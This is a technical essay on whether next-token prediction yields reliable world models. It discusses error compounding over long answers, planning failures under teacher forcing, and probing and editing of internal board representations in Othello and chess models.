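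The same calculation can be applied to Sutskever's detective novel. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and eight equally plausible suspects. A model that gives each suspect equal probability has a loss of about 2.1 nats on the criminal's name, which adds 0.00002 nats to its average over the book. Solving the mystery would therefore reduce the loss per token by about a hundredth as much as learning about pins does in chess. Following the plot would presumably help the model predict many other words too. This wider benefit is a better argument for tracking the whole chessboard than for learning a particular rule. A model that doesn't track the pieces will predict badly on almost every move of a middlegame, so training strongly favours tracking them. This counts against the claim in *LLMs aren't world models* that tracking the pieces would help prediction only marginally, although the benefit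 of learning a rare rule such as the pin really is small.

The arithmetic gives this view some support. A model's loss exceeds the ideal by at least the average probability it gives to illegal moves, so a model within 0.001 nats of the ideal would play illegal moves at most 0.1 percent of the time in positions like those in its data. But no one knows exactly how unpredictable human players are, so we can't tell from a model's loss how close it is to the ideal. The guarantee is also an average over the training positions, so a model could still fail badly in a kind of position that rarely occurs there.

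A high rate of valid moves can also be misleading. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. Their predictor ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of one in seven. With columns 1,000 squares high, it offers only valid moves in more than 99 percent of states, because a move is invalid only when its column is full. In chess, the legal moves change on almost every turn, so a predictor that ignored the board would soon offer an illegal one. But the Connect Four example shows that a predictor could get the same score with a complete record of the game or with no record.

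Small differences in loss may go with large differences in ability. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on its main evaluation text, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. OpenAI's figures support Sutskever's view that better prediction brings broader competence, but they don't show which abilities a model has gained. Loss also doesn't measure what a model gains after pre-training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026) compared publicly available reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on a combined index of capabilities still rose over time, about half as fast as the scores of the best such models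 overall.

Sutskever has become more cautious about what training achieves. In 2023 he called reliability the biggest obstacle to making the models useful. In a 2025 interview, published by Patel as *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He also wondered whether some of their mistakes occur where the pre-training data offer less support. These remarks are consistent with his original argument, which is about what a perfect predictor of legal games would have to do. A trained model can come very close to the lowest possible loss without having learned every rule.

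## The case that the fault lies in how predictors are trained and run

A model in use continues text that it has partly written itself, so a low loss on human-written text doesn't directly show how well it will do. Critics of next-token prediction have drawn two arguments from this difference, and people often confuse them. Yann LeCun argues that when a trained model is run, small chances of error add up over a long answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that training itself can fail, because a model that always sees the correct text so far may never learn to work out how an answer should begin.

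### Small errors over a long answer

LeCun, then at Meta, set out his argument in slides for a lecture at Harvard. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, pictured all possible token sequences as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Each token has some probability e of leaving the smaller tree. If there is no way back, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

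P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

This falls towards zero as n grows, so LeCun called such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The same formula, with each move as one step, came close to predicting how many of GPT-4's chess games contained an illegal move. The invented predictor that ignores pins had a 0.2 percent chance of an illegal move, as worked out earlier. Its probability of making 40 legal moves in a row is 0.998⁴⁰, or 0.92, so about 8 percent of its 40-move games will contain an illegal move. Over 100 moves the figure is 18 percent. Long texts are far less likely to be free of errors because they have more steps. At an error rate of 0.2 percent per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be entirely correct about 14 percent of the time, and a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens about twice in a billion attempts.

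The multiplication is right, so any dispute has to be about the assumptions behind it. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: e is the same at every position, errors are independent of one another, and no error can be repaired. LeCun has acknowledged one of them, independence, which he calls "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. The Harvard slide doesn't mention it, but according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, his slides for a September 2025 talk added "assuming independence of errors" and kept the same conclusion.

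The independence assumption fails when errors bunch together. Suppose one game in 50 is so confusing that the model has a 10 percent chance of an illegal move at every turn, and it makes no illegal moves in the other 49. The average is still 0.2 percent per move, but only about 2 percent of games now contain an illegal move, compared with 8 percent if errors were independent. Errors probably do bunch in chess, since some positions are full of pins and checks and others have hardly any. They probably bunch in prose too, where many tokens are nearly certain and a few are hard to predict.

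The formula gives the chance of reaching the end without an error. It does not show that errors compound, in the sense that one error causes another. A model's own output could make later errors more likely, but that claim needs separate evidence.

### When a mistake can be repaired

A bad but legal move may lose a pawn, but the game goes on. Even an illegal move need not end the game if the harness allows retries. If the model gets one retry and the second attempt is independent of the first, a 0.2 percent error rate falls to 0.0004 percent per move, or roughly one spoiled game in 6,000. In practice, the second attempt may not be independent at all, especially near zero temperature.

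In a chain of thought, a model can write down a wrong answer, notice the problem and replace it without a harness, so the probability of a wrong final answer can fall as the text gets longer. One participant in *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed*, an online discussion from GPT-4's early days, considered this enough to refute LeCun. Miranda describes the alternative to LeCun's formula as a process with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of returning to the track at each step. If the chance of leaving is 0.2 percent and the chance of returning is 10 percent, the probability of being on track settles at about 98 percent, however long the process runs.

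That works only if the model can tell that something is wrong. Another participant in the same discussion had GPT-4 play Black against Stockfish, with instructions to analyse the board, list three legal moves, choose one and then check that it was legal. GPT-4 played sensibly until White's 25th move, when a rook captured on d8 and gave check. It then proposed recapturing with the king, the queen or a rook. All three moves were illegal, and Black had no rook left. GPT-4 chose the rook capture and wrote a paragraph saying that it was legal.

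The move list gives Black's previous move as Rcd8. Players add the c only to tell two rooks apart, but Black had just one by then. GPT-4 may have miscounted the rooks a move or more before the illegal capture, and the extra letter then stayed in its input as apparent evidence of a second rook. The final check used the same mistaken position as the move, so it was unlikely to catch the error. An outside program that stores the position would have caught it.

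To properly test whether LeCun's curve or the two-state process fits better, Miranda proposes taking a model that works with a strict checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and measuring its success rate at different lengths. The post gives no results, but others have measured accuracy on long tasks, and those measurements are as relevant to the architecture as to this argument.

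LeCun told Fridman that a system can search for a good answer by generating many candidate texts and selecting the best, but he called this "incredibly wasteful". He said a system should instead plan its answer in an abstract form and only then turn the plan into words. His objection to a model that drafts, checks and revises is therefore mainly about efficiency.

### Imitators in unfamiliar situations

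The claim that errors lead to further errors has a longer history in imitation learning, in which machines learn a task by copying a teacher's actions. A car that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver may drift slightly towards the edge of the road. The driver never went there, so the recordings contain no examples of steering near the edge, and the car steers worse and drifts further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that a learner's actions affect its later inputs, which breaks the usual assumption that training and test examples come from the same source.

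They showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose that the learner goes wrong with probability e at each step as long as it is in familiar territory. In the worst case, one mistake takes it somewhere the teacher never went, and it then goes wrong at every remaining step. Over n steps, the expected number of mistakes is approximately

```
mistakes stay isolated:                 e × n
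one mistake spoils everything after it: e × n² / 2
```

With e at 0.2 percent, a 40-step task averages 0.08 mistakes in the first case and 1.6 in the second. At 80 steps, the first average doubles to 0.16 and the second rises to about 6.

Language models learn by imitating human writers, so how badly a slip affects them should depend on whether people make similar slips in public. A participant in the discussion of LeCun's argument observed that the internet is full of small grammatical errors followed by correct text, so a model can learn to continue correctly after one. He expected models to have the most trouble with scientific papers and other writing where people do their thinking in private. Chess databases contain many blunders and the play that followed, but almost no games that continue after an illegal move. A model that has written an illegal move, or a comment about a piece that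 isn't there, has had few examples of how to continue.

Unusual positions that arise legally seem to cause fewer errors than this account suggests. Acher's games with random openings contained almost no illegal moves, and he found that legality didn't decline in long games. Both results would be surprising if each departure from normal play made the next error much more likely.

The standard remedy is to train the learner in the situations its own actions lead to. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) let the learner act, asked the expert what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and added those answers to the training data. The method, called DAgger, did better than earlier approaches at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. An equivalent for chess would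 let a language model play its own games and have an engine supply the right move in every position. DAgger improves on the quadratic growth in error when the expert could take over after a wrong action and lose little. An expert could do so after many weak chess moves, but not after an illegal move if the harness ends the game.

### Why longer texts need not mean more errors

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the quadratic bound is less general than it looks, because it comes partly from how earlier theorists measured training error. Those theorists counted the steps at which the learner and the teacher disagree. Language models instead train on the logarithmic loss, and reducing it makes a model match both single steps and complete sequences.

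Their proof is simplest for a teacher who always does the same thing in the same situation. Until the learner and the teacher first disagree, they have been through identical situations. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whether one follows the learner's actions or the teacher's, and an error measured on the teacher's examples carries over to the learner's own attempts without growing. With m complete demonstrations, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

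shortfall ≤ 8R × ln(2N / δ) / m

Here the shortfall is how far the learner scores below the teacher, R is the highest possible total score, and N is the number of strategies the learner could represent. The formula doesn't include the length of the task. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks did not increase the shortfall. Their small tests on language generation mostly showed the same result, though less clearly.

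This is consistent with LeCun's formula because e can change. A model trained on a thousand games of 80 moves sees twice as many moves as one trained on a thousand games of 40. Since the theorem limits the error over a whole game, the limit on the error per move halves when the games are twice as long. LeCun varies n and holds e constant, which is reasonable for a finished model writing something much longer than its training texts, but ignores the effect of longer training texts on e.

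The theorem requires that the same parameters be used at every step, as they are in language models, and that the total score be limited. Human chess players don't always make the same move in the same position, but the number of demonstrations needed to learn from them still has a bound that doesn't depend on the game's length if the whole game gets a single score, such as 1 when every move is legal and 0 otherwise. If every move adds to the score, the number needed can again grow with the square of the length.

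The most doubtful condition is that some setting of the learner's parameters reproduces the teacher exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, examined what happens when no setting does, as when a small network has to model all the text on the internet. They found cases where one available model has only a small error over a whole sequence, but next-token training picks another whose error grows in proportion to the length. They also proved that, in the worst case, no training method that adds up a separate loss for each step can avoid this growth. Other methods can avoid it in principle, but they showed that for one simple family of models no efficient algorithm can come close to eliminating it, given a standard assumption from cryptography.

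LeCun's worry therefore still applies to networks whose architecture prevents them from following a long game, because their errors can build up with length even when training goes as well as possible. But if a network can represent how chess positions change, next-token training on enough complete games should not make its errors build up in this way.

### A path that training fails to teach

All these results take for granted that training produces a model that is right at nearly every step. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task for which it doesn't. A graph has a central point with several arms, each a chain of numbered points. The model receives a shuffled list of the links, the number of the centre and the number at the end of one arm, which is the goal. It has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. A small example with two arms might look like this:

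```
links:   9>28   7>12   31>5   7>44   12>31   44>9
start:   7
goal:    28
answer:  7  44  9  28
```

Each link lists the number nearer the centre first. Two links lead from the centre, 7, to 12 and to 44, and nothing in them shows which leads to 28. The easy method is to work backwards from the goal, 28. The only link ending in 28 starts at 9, the only link ending in 9 starts at 44, and the link ending in 44 starts at 7. Reversing that chain gives the answer.

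During training, the model predicts each number of the answer with the correct earlier numbers in its input, whatever it would have written itself. This is called teacher forcing, and it is how developers normally carry out next-token training. Here it gives most of the answer away:

1. To predict 9, the model already has 44 in its input. It only has to find the link that begins with 44 and copy the other end.
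2. To predict 28, it already has 9 and can do the same again.
3. To predict 44, it has only 7, and two links begin with 7. This is the one step that requires finding the right arm.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the copying a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. They trained three models on 200,000 graphs each: a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models), the larger pretrained transformer GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs but different numbers, so the test was in distribution.

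All three did about as well as picking an arm at random and following it to the end. They found the right path 48 to 50 percent of the time with two arms, 19 to 20 percent with five, and 8 to 10 percent with ten. The models had trained on these graphs until they got every training example right, so they had memorised the first steps of graphs they had seen without learning how to find the first step in a new one.

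Further tests traced the failure to the first step. When the experimenters supplied a random first step, the models followed that arm to its end in at least 95 percent of cases with up to ten arms, whether or not it led to the goal. When they supplied the correct first step, the small transformer completed the path almost perfectly, even with 40 steps. LeCun's accumulating errors therefore had almost nothing to do with the poor results. The models chose the wrong arm at the start and then followed it correctly, so a program that checked each step for a valid link would find no errors.

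### Why the first step stays out of reach

Learning the first step would have lowered the models' loss substantially, but they had no way to learn it gradually. Guessing between two arms adds 0.69 nats of loss on that token, and guessing among ten adds 2.3, whereas ignoring pins in the earlier example added 0.002 nats per move. To choose the first step, a model has to chain several backward lookups, one for each link in the arm. If any lookup is wrong, the chain ends up somewhere arbitrary and the guess is no better than chance. Getting three lookups out of four right therefore doesn't lower the loss, so training has no partial progress to build on.

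Bachmann and Nagarajan show that, under some assumptions, the search grows exponentially with the number of lookups. If each lookup has 10 candidate operations and the path needs 5 lookups, there are 100,000 combinations to try, and only one of them lowers the loss. The later numbers in the answer could have helped the model learn the search in stages, because the number just before the goal takes one backward lookup and the one before that takes two. But once a model can copy those numbers from the text so far, predicting them no longer teaches it to look backward. When the experimenters trained GPT-2 Large on the first step alone, it still scored 50 percent with two arms and 19 percent with five, so the first step is hard to learn without the gradual training that the later numbers would provide if the model couldn't copy them.

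Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that fiction has the same problem. Suppose a friend betrays the hero halfway through a story and later turns out to be a double agent. An author plans the secret before writing the betrayal, but a model in training has to predict the betrayal before it sees the explanation. By the time it has to predict the explanation, the earlier events are in its input and make the explanation fairly easy to fit. They conjecture that a model trained this way would write arbitrary twists and then force an explanation onto them. Predicting the last page of Sutskever's detective novel rewards following a plot, but it may do little to teach a model to plan one. Their paper does not test the conjecture about stories.

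Illegal moves don't fit this explanation well. Whether a knight may capture on d4 depends entirely on moves already played, so a model doesn't need to work out a later move first. It needs to look ahead only in notations that give the starting square before the destination, where it must avoid choosing a piece that has no legal move. Weak planning fits better. A quiet move that prepares a sacrifice is hard to predict, but once it is in the game record, the captures that follow are often obvious. A model could learn to predict the captures and treat the quiet move as arbitrary. The path-finding experiments show that this could happen even with unlimited examples, though they don't show that it happens in chess.

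### Predicting further ahead, or in another order

If copying causes the failure, then preventing it should help. Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two changes. One was to have the model write the path backwards from the goal, so that every step needs just one lookup. The other was to replace the correct earlier steps in the input with a meaningless placeholder, so that the model had to predict the whole path at once from the list of links. The results for GPT-2 Large, as percentages of paths entirely correct, were:

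| Arms | Points on path, with centre | Normal training | Path written backwards | Whole path at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

The network can represent and learn the solution, since it succeeded on the backward version. Predicting everything at once worked on three of the five kinds of graph and failed completely on the other two, apparently because the task became so hard that the model couldn't fit even the training data. The models trained from scratch almost always failed with this method. Where GPT-2 Large succeeded, it learned the end of the path first and the beginning last, as expected if it was working backwards from the goal.

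Developers can also use a milder version, multi-token prediction, in which a model predicts the next few tokens at each position instead of only one. *Semformer* (Yin, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested it on the same task with three tokens. The model did no better than guessing on seven of eight kinds of graph. It succeeded on the kind with 20 arms and short paths, probably because the three predicted points there include the one just before the goal, which takes only a single lookup to find. On a path of 20 points, the next three are all far from the goal, and once a model has guessed the first, it can get the other two by copying.

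Yin and colleagues had more success by making the model predict a compressed summary of the entire answer before writing any of it. It found the right path at least 98 percent of the time on all eight kinds of graph. With the same number of extra tokens but no summary to predict, accuracy stayed at chance, so the benefit came from the training target, not the additional computation. The model still generalized poorly to graphs with more arms than those it was trained on. After training on graphs with 20 arms, it scored 60 percent with 21 arms, 22 percent with 23 and 3 percent with 25.

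This resembles LeCun's proposal to plan in an abstract form before writing, but the system still produces its answer one token at a time. The summary is added to next-token prediction, so the result supports changing the training target more than it supports abandoning token-by-token writing.

The order of prediction affects what a model can recall as well as what it can plan. Researchers use the name "reversal curse" for cases where a model learns a fact in one direction and can't retrieve it in the other. It may learn from "Paris is the capital of France" to say which country Paris is the capital of, yet fail when someone asks for the capital of France. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, traced this to the training target. The probability of two items A and B occurring together can be written in two ways:

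P(A) × P(B given A) = P(B) × P(A given B)

The two sides are equal for true probabilities, but next-token training on texts where A comes first adjusts only the left side, so the network's estimates for the right side need not agree. In a test with made-up pairs of keys and values, ordinary next-token models retrieved the value from the key 100 percent of the time and the key from the value 0 percent of the time. Training on the same tokens in reverse order didn't help, because it also scrambled the names inside each pair. Models that learned to predict any part of the text from any other part scored 100 percent in both directions. On invented biographies, these models named the person from a date of birth 68 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for next-token models.

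Kitouni and colleagues also saw signs of better planning on a small graph task, which fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's diagnosis. But both groups worked with small models, and Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that they don't know whether the planning failure extends to very large models or to ordinary text. They add that a model might avoid the failure if it saw step-by-step solutions to similar problems during pre-training, or if it writes a chain of thought. A model that traces the path back from the goal before answering turns the task into the backward version, which GPT-2 Large learned on every kind of graph in the table. Finished answers don't teach a model to do this because they leave out the working, as do most records of chess games.

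## Whether models trained on moves hold a board inside them

Counting illegal moves can't show whether a model tracks the board, but researchers with access to a network's parameters can look for the board directly. As a network processes each token, each layer turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. If the network tracks the position, its activations should contain the position in some form, even though training never specified that form.

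### Reading and editing the activations

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact from the activations. Suppose that a layer produces 512 numbers after each move, a₁ to a₅₁₂, and a researcher wants to know whether they reveal what is on d7. The square may be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour, so there are 13 possibilities. A linear probe computes a score for each one:

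score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅₁₂a₅₁₂

Each possibility has its own weights w, and the probe's answer is the possibility with the highest score. The researcher leaves the network unchanged and fits only these weights, using games for which a chess program supplies the true position, then tests the probe on new games.

An accurate probe can mislead in two ways. First, the probe may be computing the position itself, since activations carry traces of the moves and a powerful classifier could reconstruct it from those. Researchers therefore keep the probe simple and fit the same kind of probe to an untrained network for comparison. Second, the network may contain the information but not use it, in which case altering that information would not change the moves the network predicts.

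To deal with the second problem, researchers leave the move list alone but change the activations partway through the computation so that the probe reads a different board. They then check which moves the network predicts. If those moves are legal on the altered board and illegal on the real one, the network must be using the pattern the probe found.

### Asking a chess model where the pieces are

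In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues tested for an internal board using a model's predictions rather than its activations. Their notation gives a move's starting square first, so a model that receives a game followed by "f1" has to complete a move for whatever piece is on f1. If a bishop is there and the model answers "g1", it has probably failed to track which piece is on f1. If it answers "g2" when another white piece is on g2, it has probably failed to track the piece blocking the move.

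Toshniwal and colleagues tested models on 1,000 positions that arose after 51 to 100 moves, counting each player's turn as one move. Given the starting square of the piece that the player actually moved next, a 12-layer model trained on 200,000 games predicted a legal destination 97.7 percent of the time. A model trained on 15,000 games did so 74.0 percent of the time. When the models were given the square of a different piece that could move, the figures fell to 91.9 and 65.5 percent. Toshniwal and colleagues point out that such a piece may have legal moves but no sensible ones, and the training games contained few pointless moves.

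Another version of the model saw the letter of the moving piece before 15 percent of the moves in training. Given a game followed by "N", it had to name the square of a knight that could move. After training on 200,000 games, it was right every time when asked about the kind of piece that actually moved next, and 99.6 percent of the time when asked about other kinds. The letters gave this model some information that the plain notation lacks, but it would still be hard to answer so accurately without tracking the pieces in some way. The study didn't determine what form the tracking took inside the network.

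### Changing the board in an Othello network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked inside a network trained on Othello, which has simpler rules than chess. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, but the move list records only where players placed discs.

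Li and colleagues' network, Othello-GPT, had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square a player can choose. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction in new games was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. To rule out memorisation, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

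Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong on at least 20 percent of squares. A probe with an extra layer was wrong on only 1.7 percent at its best, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a nonlinear form.

That conclusion depended on how they had labelled the discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. The probes classified 99.6 percent of squares correctly. The same internal pattern stands for a black disc on one turn and a white disc on the next, so a linear probe can't recover colour from it. When a probe fails, the model may still hold the information in a form that researchers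 haven't tested for.

Both teams also altered the network's activations. Li and colleagues did this in 1,000 positions, adjusting the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing legal moves and illegal ones as errors. Errors fell from 2.68 per position before the change to 0.12 after it. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, so the network can't have copied its answers from any game. Errors there fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got similar results simply by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations.

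This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses an internal board. But it doesn't update a stored board after each move, as a chess engine does. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer would need as many layers as a game has moves to update the board move by move, and Othello games last up to 60 moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers, so it has to work out much of the position afresh from the move list. It therefore only loosely meets Marcus's demand for a persistent, updatable model.

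Nanda and colleagues also found signs that the network has a second method for predicting legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it often worked out the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, which suggests that it uses both methods.

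*From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes linear probes that classify a move in OthelloGPT's input as legal or as illegal for one of three reasons: the square is unavailable, the move traps no opposing discs, or the move would be legal only for the other player.

### The same method in chess

The Othello interventions worked on a network trained on random games, but Nanda and colleagues' techniques gave poor results on one trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the second network had been trained on too few games. He trained two transformers, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, on 16 million human chess games from Lichess. The models received each game one character at a time and had no other information about chess.

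The larger model played legal moves 99.8 percent of the time and scored 64 percent against the weakest level of Stockfish, estimated at about 1300 Elo. By the tenth move, none of 100 sampled games matched any game in the training data. Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6 percent of squares, compared with about 75 percent for an untrained network.

With 64 squares on the board, an accuracy of 99.6 percent means about one wrong square in every four positions. One wrong square can matter a lot, as the pinned knight on c6 showed. Yet only about one in 500 of the model's moves was illegal. Either most of the wrong squares didn't affect the chosen move, or some of the errors came from the probe rather than the network.

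In 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move, subtracted that piece's pattern from the activations and sampled new moves. Without the edit, only 41 percent of the larger model's moves were legal on a board that lacked the piece, mostly because the model kept moving the missing piece. With the edit, 92 percent were legal. The edit was somewhat crude, as it also made the positions of other pawns less distinct.

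Human games vary in quality, so estimating the players' skill helps a model predict their moves. A probe on the larger model classified White as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen computed the average difference between the activations in strong and weak players' games and added it to the model's activations during play. In normal games, this raised the model's score against Stockfish only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent, while subtracting it cut the score to 11.9 percent.

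The effect was much larger in games that began with 20 random moves. The model scored 16.7 percent in these games, and adding the skill pattern raised that to 43.2 percent. A skill probe classified 99.4 percent of them as played by weak players. Karvonen suggests that the model predicted more bad moves because the opening was senseless, much as Yudkowsky's actress reproduces someone else's mistakes. If so, part of its weakness in strange positions came from a reasonable prediction about the players rather than an inability to play better.

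*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) later cast doubt on how much such boards influence play. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models of 86 million parameters each and tested them against opponents that played legally and tried to provoke illegal moves. One opponent always chose the move that made the probe's reading of the board least accurate, which should have been an effective attack if the models relied on the board that the probe reads. Against an ordinary next-token model trained on 10 million random games, this opponent provoked an illegal move in 54 percent of games, compared with 67 percent for an opponent that moved at random. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the probed boards played no causal role in most of their models.

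They read the board from the last layer, which may explain part of the disagreement. When Karvonen edited one layer at a time in his smaller model, editing the fifth of eight layers worked best, with 85.5 percent of the resulting moves legal on the altered board. Editing the last layer gave 42.5 percent, barely more than the 41 percent without any edit. The network has largely computed its move by the last layer, so a probe may still find a board there that no longer affects the output.

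### Two routes to the same place

A model's internal board may influence its next move and still be inconsistent. In the opening used earlier, two move orders led to the same position, with a knight pinned. If a model allows the knight to capture after one order but not the other, it doesn't represent the position consistently, even if its most likely move is legal both times.

Vafa and colleagues turned this into two tests in 2024. The first, sequence compression, takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The second, sequence distinction, takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model allows the continuations that are valid only after the first. In both tests, a continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every token in it a probability above 1 percent.

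The continuations have to be several tokens long, as their version of Connect Four shows. Two grids can hold different arrangements of discs but still have room in all seven columns, so the same next moves are valid in both. In one of their examples, a sequence must be at least four moves long to be valid for one grid and invalid for the other. The predictor that ignores the grid therefore scores zero on recognising different states, even though it is near-perfect on single moves.

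They also trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each text gave a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "east". One model learned from shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. Their results, in percent, were:

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds location | Same-state test | Different-state test | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
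|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 | 99 | 69 | 8 |
| Shortest with traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 | 96 | 52 | 3 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 |

The different-state column gives the share of distinguishing continuations that the model got right. For the detours, the experimenters sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one, with the stated probability at each step.

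The first model found the shortest route 97 percent of the time, and a probe could usually read its location from the activations. But when two routes led to the same place, the model treated them differently in nine cases out of ten, and replacing one turn in a hundred made nearly a third of its routes fail. It had seen only efficient routes in training, so a detour put it in an unfamiliar situation, much like the self-driving car that drifts towards the edge of the road.

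Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. It had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they instead added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. So occasional random errors in using a good map don't fully explain the model's mistakes.

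But the same-state test is strict. It samples 30 continuations for each pair of sequences and fails the pair if a single token in any of them falls below the threshold. If each continuation had 30 turns, a pair would have to pass 900 checks, and a model with an independent 1-in-1,300 chance of failing each check would fail half the pairs. The random-walk model did fail half, yet 97 percent of its routes stayed valid when the experimenters replaced half of its turns. A low score shows that a model isn't perfectly consistent, but doesn't measure how much the inconsistency will matter in use.

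The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games passed, scoring 98 percent on the same-state test and completing nearly every game legally, whatever detours the experimenters added. The version trained on championship games scored 0 percent, and with detours on 10 percent of moves, only 5 percent of its games stayed legal. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa suggests that models learn more from random games because these include bad moves that champions would never play. But the random-game version was also trained on nearly 180 times as many games. Karvonen's success with 16 million human games suggests that quantity matters, although the taxi models show that a model can do well on probes and still be inconsistent.

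### Orbits without gravity

A model that has learned how a world works should also be able to use that knowledge for a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this on a transformer with 109 million parameters that they had trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

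To find out what law the model was following, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of predictions. On five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, all of them nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same program recovered Newton's law when they applied it to a predictor that received the true masses and positions.

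They compare the transformer to Kepler, who described the planets' orbits accurately without knowing about gravity. A model can predict the next point on an orbit without computing the force if it has another way to continue the curve. Low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has found the explanation a physicist would give, which weakens Sutskever's argument that good prediction requires understanding what produced the text.

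The failure may not be inherent to prediction, though. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced it partly to how the original model received positions. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, and at the start of training the network had no information about which tokens stood for nearby places. Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers instead and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would do less damage. Given a long history of positions, their transformer fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. When they limited its input to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces.

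Limiting a model to recent inputs suits planets because a planet's last two positions are enough to calculate the next one, but the last few moves of a chess game don't determine where all the pieces are. When Toshniwal and colleagues limited their best-trained model to the most recent 50 tokens, its legal-destination score fell from 97.7 to 95.8 percent, and the drop was larger for models with less training.

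### Enough of the board for the next move

Vafa, Chang and colleagues also asked whether models trained on Othello use the board when they learn something new. They gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained the models briefly on 100 labelled examples, and checked whether different move orders leading to the same board received the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, a transformer scored about 0.70 whether or not it had first learned Othello. Learning the game first helped four other architectures, but none of them did better than the transformer.

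They then trained a model to write out the whole board. It often got squares wrong, but the board it wrote frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The models tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves. That makes sense for a network that works out the position anew at each turn, because it can ignore a disc that doesn't affect the current move and still recover it from the move list later.

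They connect this with a 2024 analysis of Othello-GPT by the pseudonymous researcher jylin04, Karvonen and others, who described its computations as a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb that usually work. To invent an example, one rule might be that if the opponent has just played C4, the disc beside it on D4 now belongs to the opponent. This is often right, since a new disc must trap a neighbour, but the trapped disc may lie in another direction. With enough such rules, a network could get nearly every square right without a general procedure for flipping discs.

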